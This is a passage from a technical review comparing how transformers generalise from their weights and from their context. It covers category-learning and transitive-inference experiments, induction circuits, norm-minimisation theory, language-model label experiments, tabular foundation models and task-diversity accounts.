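Other experiments with small networks show that learning in the weights does not always produce rules. Russin and colleagues trained a network on the locations of nine of 25 coloured animals, where one feature set the horizontal position and the other the vertical. The network learned these nine but failed on the other 16. After training on many such tasks, a network could locate new combinations from nine examples in its context, at least when the examples came in an orderly sequence.

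In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with about 6,000 to 10,000 parameters to answer questions about two objects, one on the left and one on the right, each with a colour and a shape. The training data included three kinds of question, such as the colour of the right object, but none about that object's shape. When asked for its shape, the models were right between 15% and 23% of the time, depending on how they received the description of the objects. Guessing would give 25%. Some of the models usually gave the shape of the left object instead.

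Ootani takes this as evidence for the exemplar bias in context, because the description of the objects came with the question. But the networks had learned how to answer questions through gradient updates, so their failure to combine "right" with "shape" is just as much a failure to generalise from weights. Ootani also notes that the networks could answer the training questions by memorised lookup, so training did not encourage them to combine the two.

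These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues because the tasks differ. A network has to ignore one feature to label BX correctly, but it has to combine two relevant features to locate a new coloured animal or name the shape of the right object. Psychologists might call both rule-following, but success at the first kind of task is weak evidence about success at the second.

### What the two biases are good for, and what remains untested

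Chan and colleagues suggest that the two biases suit the data usually found in prompts and in training sets. A prompt often contains too few examples to establish a reliable rule, so it makes sense to compare a new case with all of them. Models usually learn their weights from large, noisy datasets, where relying on few features helps to avoid spurious correlations. Chan and colleagues conclude that developers should consider which kind of generalisation they want before deciding whether to put information in the weights or in the context. This is a reasonable account of when each bias helps, but not of how the small networks acquired theirs, since those networks never trained on large, noisy, natural data.

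The design cannot isolate the effect of where the information is stored, because the amount of information and the training history changed along with it. The networks tested on their weights had trained on the partial exposure data for millions of queries, while those tested on their context had trained on a different task and then saw twelve examples. The experiment also used just two features and one withheld combination, and included no analysis of what the networks computed internally.

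Nobody seems to have published an attempt in 2025 or 2026 to repeat the experiment with the same kind of stimuli. Other papers nevertheless cite the result as established. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics paper, presents it as a general fact about transformers. Lampinen and colleagues are more careful in their 2025 study of fine-tuning and prompting. They cite it among the evidence that the two kinds of learning have different biases, and add that other researchers consider the two more alike than they seem.

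## Transitive inference from weights and from context

If we know that Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carol, we can make the transitive inference that Anna is taller than Carol. In the category experiments, small transformers answered by rule from their weights and by resemblance from their context, but they only had to decide which feature of an object mattered. A transitive inference combines several facts, so a learner cannot copy the answer from one of them. Geerts and colleagues used transitive inference to compare the two kinds of learning and examined what their networks computed internally.

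### How people and animals learn an order

In a typical experiment, the learner sees adjacent pairs from a hidden order of five items, A to E, and gets a reward for choosing the earlier item. The experimenter then tests pairs of items that never appeared together. Choosing A over E proves little, because A was always right in training and E always wrong. The informative pair is B and D, since each was right in half of its training trials.

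Early verbal tests suggested that young children could not make transitive inferences. According to *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons*, a later non-verbal version with training and feedback showed that children under seven could. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) describes the first animal study, in which squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-olds. Researchers have since reported some form of the ability in at least 20 species.

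Two patterns recur in these studies. In the symbolic distance effect, accuracy rises with the number of steps between two items, so B against E is easier than B against C. In the terminal item effect, pairs that include the first or last item are easier than pairs from the middle. Answers to easier pairs also tend to be faster. Among the students Jensen and colleagues tested, distance affected speed more clearly than accuracy.

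The distance effect is a clue to how learners solve the task. Learners that reason link by link, from B to C and from C to D, have more chances to go wrong when the items are further apart, whereas learners that have placed the items along a mental line can tell distant items apart more easily. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* notes that accuracy generally rises with distance, which favours the mental-line strategy. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) turns both strategies into algorithms and adds simple noise. Accuracy then rises with distance when the algorithm compares positions on a line, and falls with distance when it follows links.

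A learner that chooses B over D may just prefer items with a better record of reward, without having represented their order. To test this, Jensen and colleagues gave three macaques and 33 students extra practice on F and G before teaching them a seven-item list. Although F had by then earned many rewards, the monkeys chose it less than half the time when it first appeared with an unfamiliar item. The students chose it about 80% of the time at first, but quickly corrected themselves. Both results are hard to explain by reward alone. Honey bees, however, seem to depend on reward history, according to *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*.

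### Seven images and adjacent pairs

Geerts and colleagues used seven handwritten characters from Omniglot, ranked A to G. Each token held two characters side by side, and the correct answer was +1 if the first ranked higher and −1 if lower. Their transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feedforward networks, which made it easier to analyse.

Each training sequence contained twelve labelled pairs, followed by a question about two items adjacent in the ranking. The in-weights model trained on one fixed ranking, with irrelevant, randomly labelled pairs in its context. The in-context model trained on a new ranking in every sequence, with all six adjacent pairs in its context, each shown in both orders.

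Seven characters make 21 pairs, of which six are adjacent and nine others include A or G. That leaves BD, BE, BF, CE, CF and DF, which a model cannot answer just by knowing which characters are at the ends. Nothing in the training data implied that the relation was transitive, and a model that handled only adjacent pairs would have scored perfectly in training, so the test measures an inductive bias.

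The in-weights model ordered non-adjacent pairs above chance at every distance. It did better at longer distances and on pairs with an end character, as people and animals do. The in-context model answered adjacent pairs correctly. On non-adjacent pairs, it was above chance when the pair included A or G but at chance on the six inner pairs. Ten runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern, and adding feedforward networks to the in-context model did not change it.

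The in-context model did learn to order the inner pairs when Geerts and colleagues added questions about non-adjacent pairs to its training, but it still showed no distance effect.

### How matching works, and why it fails

The in-context model had learned an induction circuit, a set of attention heads in successive layers that find an earlier match for the current item and copy what followed it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe the standard two-layer form. Applied to the pair BC, it works like this:

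1. The context contains a token for BC, followed by a token for its label, +1.
2. In the first layer, a head at the label token attends to the token just before it and copies information from it. The label token now represents both "+1" and "came after BC".
3. The model reaches the question, which is BC again. In the second layer, the query vector for BC matches the key of the label token that carries BC.
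4. The head copies the value stored there, and the model answers +1.

If the question is BD, the third step finds no match because no label in the context follows BD. The answer depends on combining BC with CD through C, which does not appear in the question, so the circuit has no way to search for it.

Partial matches do not help either. Suppose the model lets every context pair vote if it has the same first or the same second character as the question:

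| Question | Same first character | Same second character | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD | BC (+1), BA (−1) | CD (+1), ED (−1) | 0 |
| BF | BC (+1), BA (−1) | EF (+1), GF (−1) | 0 |
| AC | AB (+1) | BC (+1), DC (−1) | +1 |
| AG | AB (+1) | FG (+1) | +2 |

The votes cancel for every inner pair, because each inner character beats one neighbour and loses to the other, but the votes give the right answer whenever a pair includes an end character. Geerts and colleagues observed this pattern, although they did not test whether their model votes in this way. They explain it by noting that a character with only one neighbour in the context must be at an end. Under either explanation, a model can show an advantage for end characters without making any transitive inference.

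To check that the circuit produced the answers, the researchers measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the correct context item minus its average attention to the others. Induction strength rose sharply as the loss fell, around 12,000 updates into training. Removing one head at a time had little effect on accuracy, except for one head whose induction strength was low. They then removed all the second-layer heads except this one and one other, and accuracy now depended on the other head's induction strength.

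Several heads probably do the same matching, so the model can work without any one of them, while the unusual head passes on information that they all need. The ablations support the account of how the model answers adjacent pairs. The model's failure on inner pairs then follows from how the circuit works.

The internal activity of the two models also differed. Geerts and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most across questions. The in-weights model's main direction accounted for about 41% of the variance and arranged the pairs by signed distance, from GA at one extreme to AG at the other. Adjacent pairs lay in the middle, close to the boundary between the two answers, where mistakes are most likely.

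In the in-context model, the main direction accounted for about 73% of the variation in activity, but it separated only the adjacent pairs by their answers. Neither it nor the next direction, at about 4%, separated DF from FD. The higher percentage means that a distinction other than rank dominated the activity. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that small transformers that learned from adjacent comparisons placed items along a line. The models' confidence grew with the distance between items, even when their accuracy was at its maximum.

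### Why gradient training produces an order

The in-weights model could have memorised its training pairs one by one. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, explain why gradient training may produce a ranking instead. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, write the output of the models covered by the theory as

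output for (j, k) = r_j − r_k + t_jk

Here r_j is a score for item j, and t_jk is a separate memory for the pair j and k, which is zero if the pair was not in training. A model with only scores makes transitive inferences automatically, because if B scores higher than C and C scores higher than D, then B scores higher than D. A model with only pair memories is a lookup table and cannot answer new pairs.

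Most networks fall between these extremes. In the theory, a network's position is given by its conjunctivity factor α, from 0 for scores alone to 1 for pair memories alone. Networks with one hidden layer typically have an α between 0 and 0.3.

Many combinations of scores and memories fit the training pairs equally well. As in the category example, gradient descent favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, a preference called norm minimisation. At α = 0.2, the quantity it minimises is, up to a constant factor,

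cost = (sum of squared scores) + 2 × (sum of squared pair memories)

Suppose a model has to output 1 for each of AB, BC, CD and DE. Pair memories alone would each have to be 1, at a cost of 2 × 4 = 8. Scores alone would have to be 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, at a cost of 10. The cheapest solution combines the two and costs about 4.4. Its scores are 0.91, 0.36, 0, −0.36 and −0.91, and pair memories make up the difference:

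| Pair | Steps apart | Score difference | Pair memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| BC | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| BD | 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| AC | 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| AD | 3 | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
| AE | 4 | 1.82 | 0 | 1.82 |

The ranking emerges because scores take less storage than memorised pairs. B's score helps the model order both AB and BC, whereas a memorised pair helps with only that pair. BD was never in training, but the model orders it correctly using the scores it learned for the training pairs.

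Both behavioural signatures follow if noise affects the output, because a larger output is less likely to change sign. Among the untrained pairs, the output grows with distance, and it is larger for AC than for BD, although both pairs are two steps apart.

In this example, the trained pairs also have a larger margin than BD. Some experiments on people find a similar advantage for trained pairs, but Geerts and colleagues saw no clear sign of it in their in-weights model. In the theory, the advantage disappears as α approaches 0, where the output is 2 for BD and 1 for every trained pair. Their transformer may therefore have relied mostly on scores, but they did not measure its α.

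The theory covers models with fixed internal representations, in which only the readout learns. Lippl and colleagues found that networks in the "rich regime", which change their representations substantially during training, often generalise poorly on transitive inference. The theory shows how gradient training can produce an order, but a transformer trained from scratch can also change its representations, so it remains an open question whether the in-weights transformer learned its order this way.

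### Regression training and an order from context

Geerts and colleagues trained a third model on in-context linear regression, a task that involved no ranking. Each sequence contained twelve examples of an input x and an output y = Wx plus a little noise. They drew a new W for every sequence, so the model had to estimate it from the examples. They then gave the model a context of labelled adjacent characters, without further training.

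This model ordered non-adjacent pairs from its context and showed the distance effect and the terminal item effect. Its attention spread over many positions and heads, with no sign of an induction circuit. The main direction of its internal activity accounted for about 72% of the variance and separated pairs by distance, much as in the in-weights model.

Regression favours an order because a linear function of two characters side by side has the form

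w · (x_j, x_k) = u · x_j + v · x_k

Each character contributes its own number, and the function has no term for the pair as a whole, so fitting it to adjacent comparisons is very close to using scores alone.

The model has to do the fitting in its activations as it reads. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers trained on this task learn to perform steps of gradient descent as they process the context. An example with five items shows why several steps matter. All scores start at zero, and each update raises an item's score for its wins and lowers it for its losses, in proportion to the remaining error.

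After one update, A has risen and E has fallen, while the wins and losses of B, C and D cancel, leaving them tied as in the voting table. The error on AB is now smaller than the error on BC, so in the second update B gains more from beating C than it loses to A. With a step size of 0.25, this puts B above D, with scores of 0.44, 0.06, 0, −0.06 and −0.44 for A to E.

The order spreads inwards by one item from each end per update, so a seven-item list needs three updates to separate C from E. A two-layer transformer that performed one plain update per layer would leave C and E tied. Either such pairs stay hard for the model, or it uses a more powerful procedure.

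So a transformer can use its context without matching and copying. The regression model had the same kind of labelled pairs in its prompt as the in-context model, and only its earlier training differed. The in-context model learned to match and copy because its training rewarded nothing else. Regression training taught a method that treats items separately, which favours a ranking. We can't tell from either task which method a model would learn from ordinary text.

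The experiments were also very small. No training run took more than ten minutes on a single graphics card. The relation was always a simple ranking of seven items, and the analyses of heads and internal activity came from single runs.

### Rankings in language models

*ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, on generated transitive inference problems in text, with statements about the size, weight or age of things. Current models are much stronger, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores.

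Nearly all the models did better when the statements followed the ranking, or exactly reversed it, than when they came in random order. They also did better when the statements agreed with real-world knowledge ("whales are larger than minnows") than when the statements contradicted it, in which case some models did worse than chance. Accuracy on problems about meaningless strings fell in between.

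Liu and colleagues also asked models about friendship networks. Most models handled networks of ten people at any distance, but in larger networks they were reliable only up to about six links. People usually show the reverse effect, finding more distant pairs easier. But the models had to find or count the links between two people, which requires following them, so the result does not show how language models compare ranks.

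In a later version of their paper, Geerts and colleagues used ReCogLab problems with 20 items and found the same advantage for statements that agree with real-world knowledge. They take this as evidence that language models make transitive inferences more readily from their weights than from their context. The evidence is weak, because a model that knows how big whales and goldfish are can compare the two without making a transitive inference.

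The paper's other experiment prompted models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle, and allowed only yes-or-no answers. The number line worked better than the circle in every model except the smallest. Its advantage was greatest when models could not answer from real-world knowledge, which fits the idea that a linear representation helps with inference from context.

Cheng and Lippl test learning in the weights more directly. They fine-tuned four language models, with between one and four billion parameters, on the results of games between neighbours in a ranking of nine sports teams, some of them invented. After full fine-tuning, the models predicted games between non-neighbours above chance, including games that involved neither the top nor the bottom team. They also did better on teams further apart in the ranking and on teams near its ends. Training small additions to the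 weights instead, which takes less compute, usually gave more modest gains.

Cheng and Lippl then added a result that contradicted the ranking, such as a win for the sixth team over the fourth. Their theory predicts that models may reverse the order of teams on either side of the resulting loop. Some of the fine-tuned models made this mistake, which suggests that the theory applies beyond the simple models they derived it for.

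Pretrained language models can thus form an order through gradient updates, as the small in-weights transformer did. But the fine-tuning data stated every result in both directions (the first team beats the second, and the second loses to the first), so the models never had to infer one statement from the other.

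## How pretraining changes what a model infers from its context

Small transformers use their context in the way their earlier training rewarded. After few-shot training they compared whole stimuli, and after regression training they could put items in order. Nobody designed language model pretraining to teach either behaviour, so Chan and colleagues also gave the partial exposure test to a pretrained language model. It did not behave like their small transformers.

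### Colour words, shape words and nonsense labels

The model had 70 billion parameters and had learned to predict web text. The stimuli were phrases such as "a red triangle", and the labels were nonsense words such as "hib" and "fep". Each prompt listed two or three pairings six times each, in shuffled order. The model then had to label a blue triangle, which had not appeared in any of the pairings.

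| Prompt | Hib | Fep | Rule learner's label for the blue triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | red triangle | blue square | depends on the feature it uses |
| Colour predictive | red triangle, red square | blue square | fep |
| Shape predictive | red triangle | blue square, red square | hib |

In all three prompts, a model that goes by colour answers "fep" and a model that goes by shape answers "hib".

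The control is the cue-conflict condition from Dasgupta and colleagues' original test. It is necessary because words, unlike the synthetic stimuli, have associations from pretraining, so the model may favour one feature before it reads any examples. Chan and colleagues measured rule use against this baseline:

rule score = share of answers that follow the predictive feature − share that follow the same feature in the control

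For example, a model that used colour 60% of the time in the control and 75% of the time when colour was predictive would score 15 points.

The 70-billion-parameter model had a positive score both when colour was predictive and when shape was. A fixed preference for colour could not produce this, because it would be just as strong in the control. The generalized context model could not produce it either. With the settings from the earlier worked example, it goes by colour 50% of the time in the control and 48% when colour is predictive, so its score is slightly negative. The rule's answer was also the rarer label in the example prompts, so a habit of repeating the most common label would have lowered the score. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the 70-billion-parameter model used rules, though only some of the time. The pattern was similar across four wordings, such as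 "red circle" and "a circle that is red".

In the control, the model relied on colour more often than on shape. People tend to favour shape when they extend a new name to other objects. Chan and colleagues do not explain this difference, but suggest that it may be related to how people use language. Speakers often mention an object's colour even when the listener doesn't need it.

Smaller models were less rule-based, with a lower score at 7 billion parameters and a score close to zero at 1 billion. Chan and colleagues describe the near-zero score as exemplar-based generalisation, but a model that guessed between "hib" and "fep" would also score zero. These prompts lacked the third label that the synthetic experiment used to expose guessing. The trend shows that larger models made more use of the extra pairing, but not what the smallest model was doing instead.

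The researchers did not test how the language models generalise from their weights, because that would have required controlling the pretraining data and retraining large models. They found that two kinds of transformer generalise differently from context. This does not show whether a language model generalises differently from its weights than from its context.

### The sparse-rules hypothesis

Chan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from language. Much of language follows sparse rules, which depend on few features and hold across many combinations. "Red" means much the same in "red circle" and "red car", and an English verb agrees with its subject whatever else is in the sentence. A model trained to predict such text may learn to find the feature that matters and ignore the rest. On this hypothesis, only large models learn to do this. The small transformers became rule-based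 in context after rule-based training, which shows that suitable data can have this effect.

The hypothesis makes at least three predictions:

1. If two models are the same size, the one whose pretraining data has more rule-like structure should be more rule-based in context.
2. Size should increase rule use only when the data has this structure.
3. Rule use should extend to features and labels that were not already meaningful to the model.

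The second prediction fits the finding that adding layers and attention heads did not make few-shot-trained transformers more rule-based. Chan and colleagues did not test the other two predictions on language models.

There are several rival explanations. "Blue" and "triangle" are separate words, so attention can select one and ignore the other, whereas each synthetic stimulus combined both features in a single token. This difference in format could have made a rule easier for the language model to follow. The language model had also already learned to distinguish colour from shape, while the small transformers had learned nothing similar about their two features. Or it may have matched the prompt to a kind of exercise in its training data, in which one attribute determines the name, without inferring a rule from the examples. Finally, larger models may be better at learning arbitrary labels,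 which would raise their rule scores even if they had no special tendency towards rules.

### Familiar features and familiar labels

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) examined which features language models favour. They prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled texts that fitted two explanations equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could have marked either sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on texts for which the two explanations imply different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

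The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions both strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. On tasks about pairs of sentences, the original tended to use shallow features, such as whether the sentences shared words, while the instruction-trained version used their meaning.

To move the models towards the unusual feature, the researchers in one condition replaced half the examples with texts on which the two features disagreed, and labelled these according to the unusual one. The usual feature then matched the label in only eight of 16 examples, no better than chance, while the unusual feature matched it in all 16. A rule learner should have switched completely to the unusual feature, but both models switched only partly. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-trained model followed the unusual feature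 30.5% of the time before the change and 51.6% after it, and the original GPT-3 rose from 46.9% to 65.5%.

Meaningful label words could increase a model's use of the intended feature more than unambiguous examples did. In one task, the intended feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction. The instruction-trained model followed this feature 28.7% of the time with the labels 0 and 1, 66.0% when half the examples were unambiguous, and 95.5% when the labels were words related to the genre. Meaningful label words did not help when the intended feature was sentence length.

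These results count against the third prediction. The models could follow a rule about a familiar category once the labels hinted at it, but they often failed to infer an unfamiliar rule from clear evidence. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising tasks the model has already learned. The control in Chan and colleagues' experiment removes feature preferences, so these cannot explain the positive rule scores, but familiarity with colours and shapes may have made the rules easier to find.

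Both versions of GPT-3 are now several generations old. A more recent paper, *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025), compared people and language models on the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. After seeing 16, for example, a player might accept other powers of two, which follows a rule, or numbers close to 16, which follows similarity. People switched flexibly between rules and similarity, while the language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples before they generalised. This supports the view that pretrained models lean towards rules in context, though mathematical rules are also very common in pretraining data.

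What a model infers from its examples also depends on what the labels mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in prompts, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They gave the models 16 examples of each class and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed its prompt should score below 50%. The accuracy of one large model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with every label swapped. Small models' accuracy barely changed, which suggests that they recognised the task but made little use of how the examples paired texts with labels.

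When the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Chan and colleagues also used nonsense labels, so their 1-billion-parameter model may have scored zero because it had trouble learning arbitrary labels. That would explain the trend with size without any change from exemplar-based to rule-based generalisation.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override label meanings emerges with scale. But the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could not do it, and they count it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. If behaviour decides which models are small, the claim about size is partly circular. Training also mattered, since instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM models were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but worse at following swapped labels. When labels were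 swapped, the instruction-tuned models' accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, while the ordinary versions' accuracy fell as low as 31%.

Later results have further weakened the idea of a size threshold, without settling the matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as the experiment allowed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot override label meanings from examples alone. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), however, every model, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned swapped labels on tasks that required understanding a text. Those two are not standard transformers, but they show that a language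 model doesn't need to be enormous to learn an association that contradicts what its labels mean.

### Rules from code and rules from tables

The first prediction concerns the pretraining data, and computer code is an obvious example of data with strict rules. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave language models up to eight examples of turning a statement into a question. As in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, the examples fitted both moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main auxiliary. In a second task, the models had to change past-tense verbs to the present, and the examples were consistent with the verb agreeing with either its subject or the nearest noun.

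Most of the models learned the tasks, but they varied widely on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Size did not explain the differences well. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, was clearly better at forming questions than Llama 2, with 70 billion, and about equal on verb tense. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 trained on an additional 500 billion tokens of code. The best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models had also been pretrained on a large amount of code.

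This fits the sparse-rules hypothesis, but the comparison was not controlled, because CodeLlama had also received more training overall and been fine-tuned on instructions. Both answers in these tasks also follow a rule, one about position and one about sentence structure, so training on code may help a model find the right rule without making it any less likely to generalise from exemplars.

A GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did at least as well as related models on sentences like the examples, but did worse than they did on sentences where the rules give different answers. Prompting models to write out their reasoning tended to improve question formation only on sentences like the examples.

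The models in that study are also old, and newer work compares language models with people directly. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people learned a novel verb and extended it from active to passive sentences, or the reverse, based on grammatical form, even when they associated no meaning with the verb. The language models generalised quite differently. So pretraining on huge amounts of text still does not reliably teach a model the generalisations about form that people find natural.

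Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained to predict missing values in tables. At test time, a model receives labelled rows as context, such as patients with their diagnoses, and predicts the label of a new row. The columns are numbers or categories, so word meanings cannot help, and researchers can study pretraining without language.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Learn Rules or Memorize Exemplars?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) used adapted tests to distinguish rule-based from exemplar-based generalisation in six tabular foundation models. Models with similar accuracy could generalise quite differently. Behaviour was commonly exemplar-based in the early layers and more rule-based in the deeper ones.

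If that is right, pretraining on language is not necessary for rule-like generalisation from context. The sparse-rules hypothesis can still hold in a broader form, in which any training data with enough rule-like structure leads to this generalisation. Developers often pretrain tabular models on artificial tables, so the procedure that generates the tables, called the prior, could supply the rules. Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* that researchers rarely evaluate priors separately from the models, so it's hard to know whether the prior does supply them.

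*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined 88 tabular models, each pretrained on a single dataset. How well the models predicted new data had a correlation of 0.89 with how well they retrieved relevant information from their context. The paper concludes that much of what these models learn is a robust procedure for finding similar rows and combining their labels.

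The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A network could first find similar rows and then work out which columns matter, which would make its early layers exemplar-based and its deeper layers rule-based. A correlation across models also cannot show that they only do retrieval, because a model that is good at retrieval may be good at using its context in other ways.

### Similarity that comes from the weights

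Exemplar-based generalisation depends on what the learner treats as similar, and in a pretrained model the weights largely determine that. People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone expect it in sparrows more than in whales, because they already group robins with sparrows. Psychologists call this category-based property induction. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied how it develops in language models.

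The researchers invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree of nested categories. Entities that were closer in the tree shared more properties. The training text described only which entities had which properties and never named the categories. All the names and properties were made-up words, so the models could not know anything about them beforehand. They mixed these sentences into the continued pretraining data of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, where the sentences accounted for roughly 2–4% of the tokens.

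During this training, the models also learned a new property of one entity. For the entity's nearest relative, they then gave that property a higher probability than properties they had seen only with entities from other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so it depended on the categories those properties implied.

In the next experiment, two models with about a billion parameters learned only the shared properties in training, and the new ones appeared only in the prompt. After a few repetitions of the prompt's facts, the models extended a new property to other members of the same category. They had learned the categories through gradient updates and used them to generalise from a fact in their context.

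The researchers then wrote prompts that implied a conflicting set of categories. As evidence accumulated in the prompt, the models came to follow the new categories instead of those in their weights. Sobotka and colleagues describe this as a handful of examples overriding far more training evidence. However, each example was a complete list of the properties in the new taxonomy, so the models had more evidence than a few isolated facts.

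Rules and exemplars are harder to separate in pretrained models. If a model treats two animals as similar because they belong to the same category, rather than because the words for them are alike, its comparison already reflects structure that an observer might describe as a rule.

Models trained on more ordinary text before the taxonomy generalised along it more strongly from their weights. With the same amount of data, larger models generalised less strongly than smaller ones. Larger Pythia models also memorised the individual facts faster, which may have made grouping the entities less useful. This does not contradict the trend Chan and colleagues found, because their models drew on context, but it means we cannot assume that larger models generalise better from both weights and context.

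Similarity also matters when models predict numbers. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models up to 49 input-output pairs from an unknown function and asked for the output at a new input. They drew the functions from Gaussian processes, the statistical models that Dasgupta and colleagues had used as exemplar learners. A Gaussian process has a kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree, given the distance between the inputs. Depending on the kernel, the functions are smooth or jagged.

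The main tests used three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their errors were well below those expected from copying the output of the nearest example, so the models were doing more than copying. With enough examples, their errors often came close to those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. But a Gaussian process is an exemplar learner, so matching one is not evidence of rule-based generalisation.

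To find the models' inductive bias, the researchers calculated how probable the models' predictions would be under different kernels. The jagged kernel fitted best for functions of one input, and the smoothest kernel fitted best for functions of three or four. People seem to expect smooth functions in general, so the one-input result would be a real difference between people and language models.

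However, the method is biased towards jagged kernels, because their predictions are less certain and so a large error lowers the likelihood less. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.1 under a smooth kernel and about 1 under a jagged one. A value that is off by 0.5 then has a log-probability density of about −11.1 under the smooth kernel and −1.0 under the jagged one, whatever produced it. When Akata and colleagues ran the same analysis on the predictions of actual Gaussian processes, even those of a smooth process looked more probable under the jagged kernel. After a correction, smoother kernels sometimes fitted the language models better, although the models still appeared to predict outputs that vary over short distances. The evidence that language models are biased towards jagged functions is therefore weak.

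Further training had a clearer effect. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on smooth functions both made the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions more consistent with smooth kernels and reduced its errors. The fine-tuned version tended to fit jagged functions worse than before, which may be a sign of overfitting. Gradient updates can therefore change what a model infers from examples in its context, as well as what it knows.

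### How many tasks does it take?

None of these experiments explains why pretraining produces one way of using context rather than another. Research on task diversity began to answer this by training small transformers on linear regression. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of different regression tasks in the training data while keeping the total number of sequences the same. Each task was one fixed relation between inputs and outputs.

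When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved as if every new prompt had to come from one of them. This was the best possible strategy for the training data, but it failed on new tasks. When trained on many more tasks, the transformer learned to solve new ones from its context. Above roughly 2,900 training tasks (2^11.5), it learned much as it would have with unlimited tasks.

The diversity of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In *Specialization-generalization transition in exemplar-based in-context learning*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues also varied how similar the training tasks were to one another. As the tasks became less similar, transformers went from solving new tasks only within the range they had trained on to solving tasks outside it as well.

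Pretraining data can be diverse without a large collection of datasets. Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, found that pretraining on one real table could give surprisingly good predictions on very different tables. One possible reason is that a single table contains many tasks, since any column could be predicted from the others.

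### Weighing a memorising and a generalising predictor

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of this change, describing a trained transformer as a mixture of two predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks and infers which one. The generalising predictor assumes that the task comes from the wider range from which the training tasks were drawn, so it can handle new tasks.

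In one of their experiments, each task is an urn with a fixed mix of coloured balls, and the model must predict the next ball from those it has seen. Suppose there are two colours and the reddest training urn had 80% red balls. After 18 red balls in a row, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of about 80%, because it gives no weight to redder urns. If every mix is equally likely in advance, the generalising predictor gives (18 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 95%.

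The account is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a preference between the predictors and updates it as evidence comes in. The starting preference is for the simpler predictor, and the evidence is how well each one predicts the training data. After N steps of training, the balance between them is

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α determine how fast the evidence builds up. The weight on the memorising predictor, and the resulting prediction, are

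w = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

prediction = w × memorising prediction + (1 − w) × generalising prediction

To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data needed to describe each predictor and measure the compressed size, K, in bits. A further constant, β, sets how strongly the network penalises complexity, with ΔK = ln 2 × (K_memorising^β − K_generalising^β). The memorising predictor's description must include every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

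Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 20. For the prompt with 18 red balls, the formula gives:

| Training steps | η | Weight on memorising | Predicted probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −10 | 0.00005 | 95% |
| 32,400 | −2 | 0.12 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 88% |
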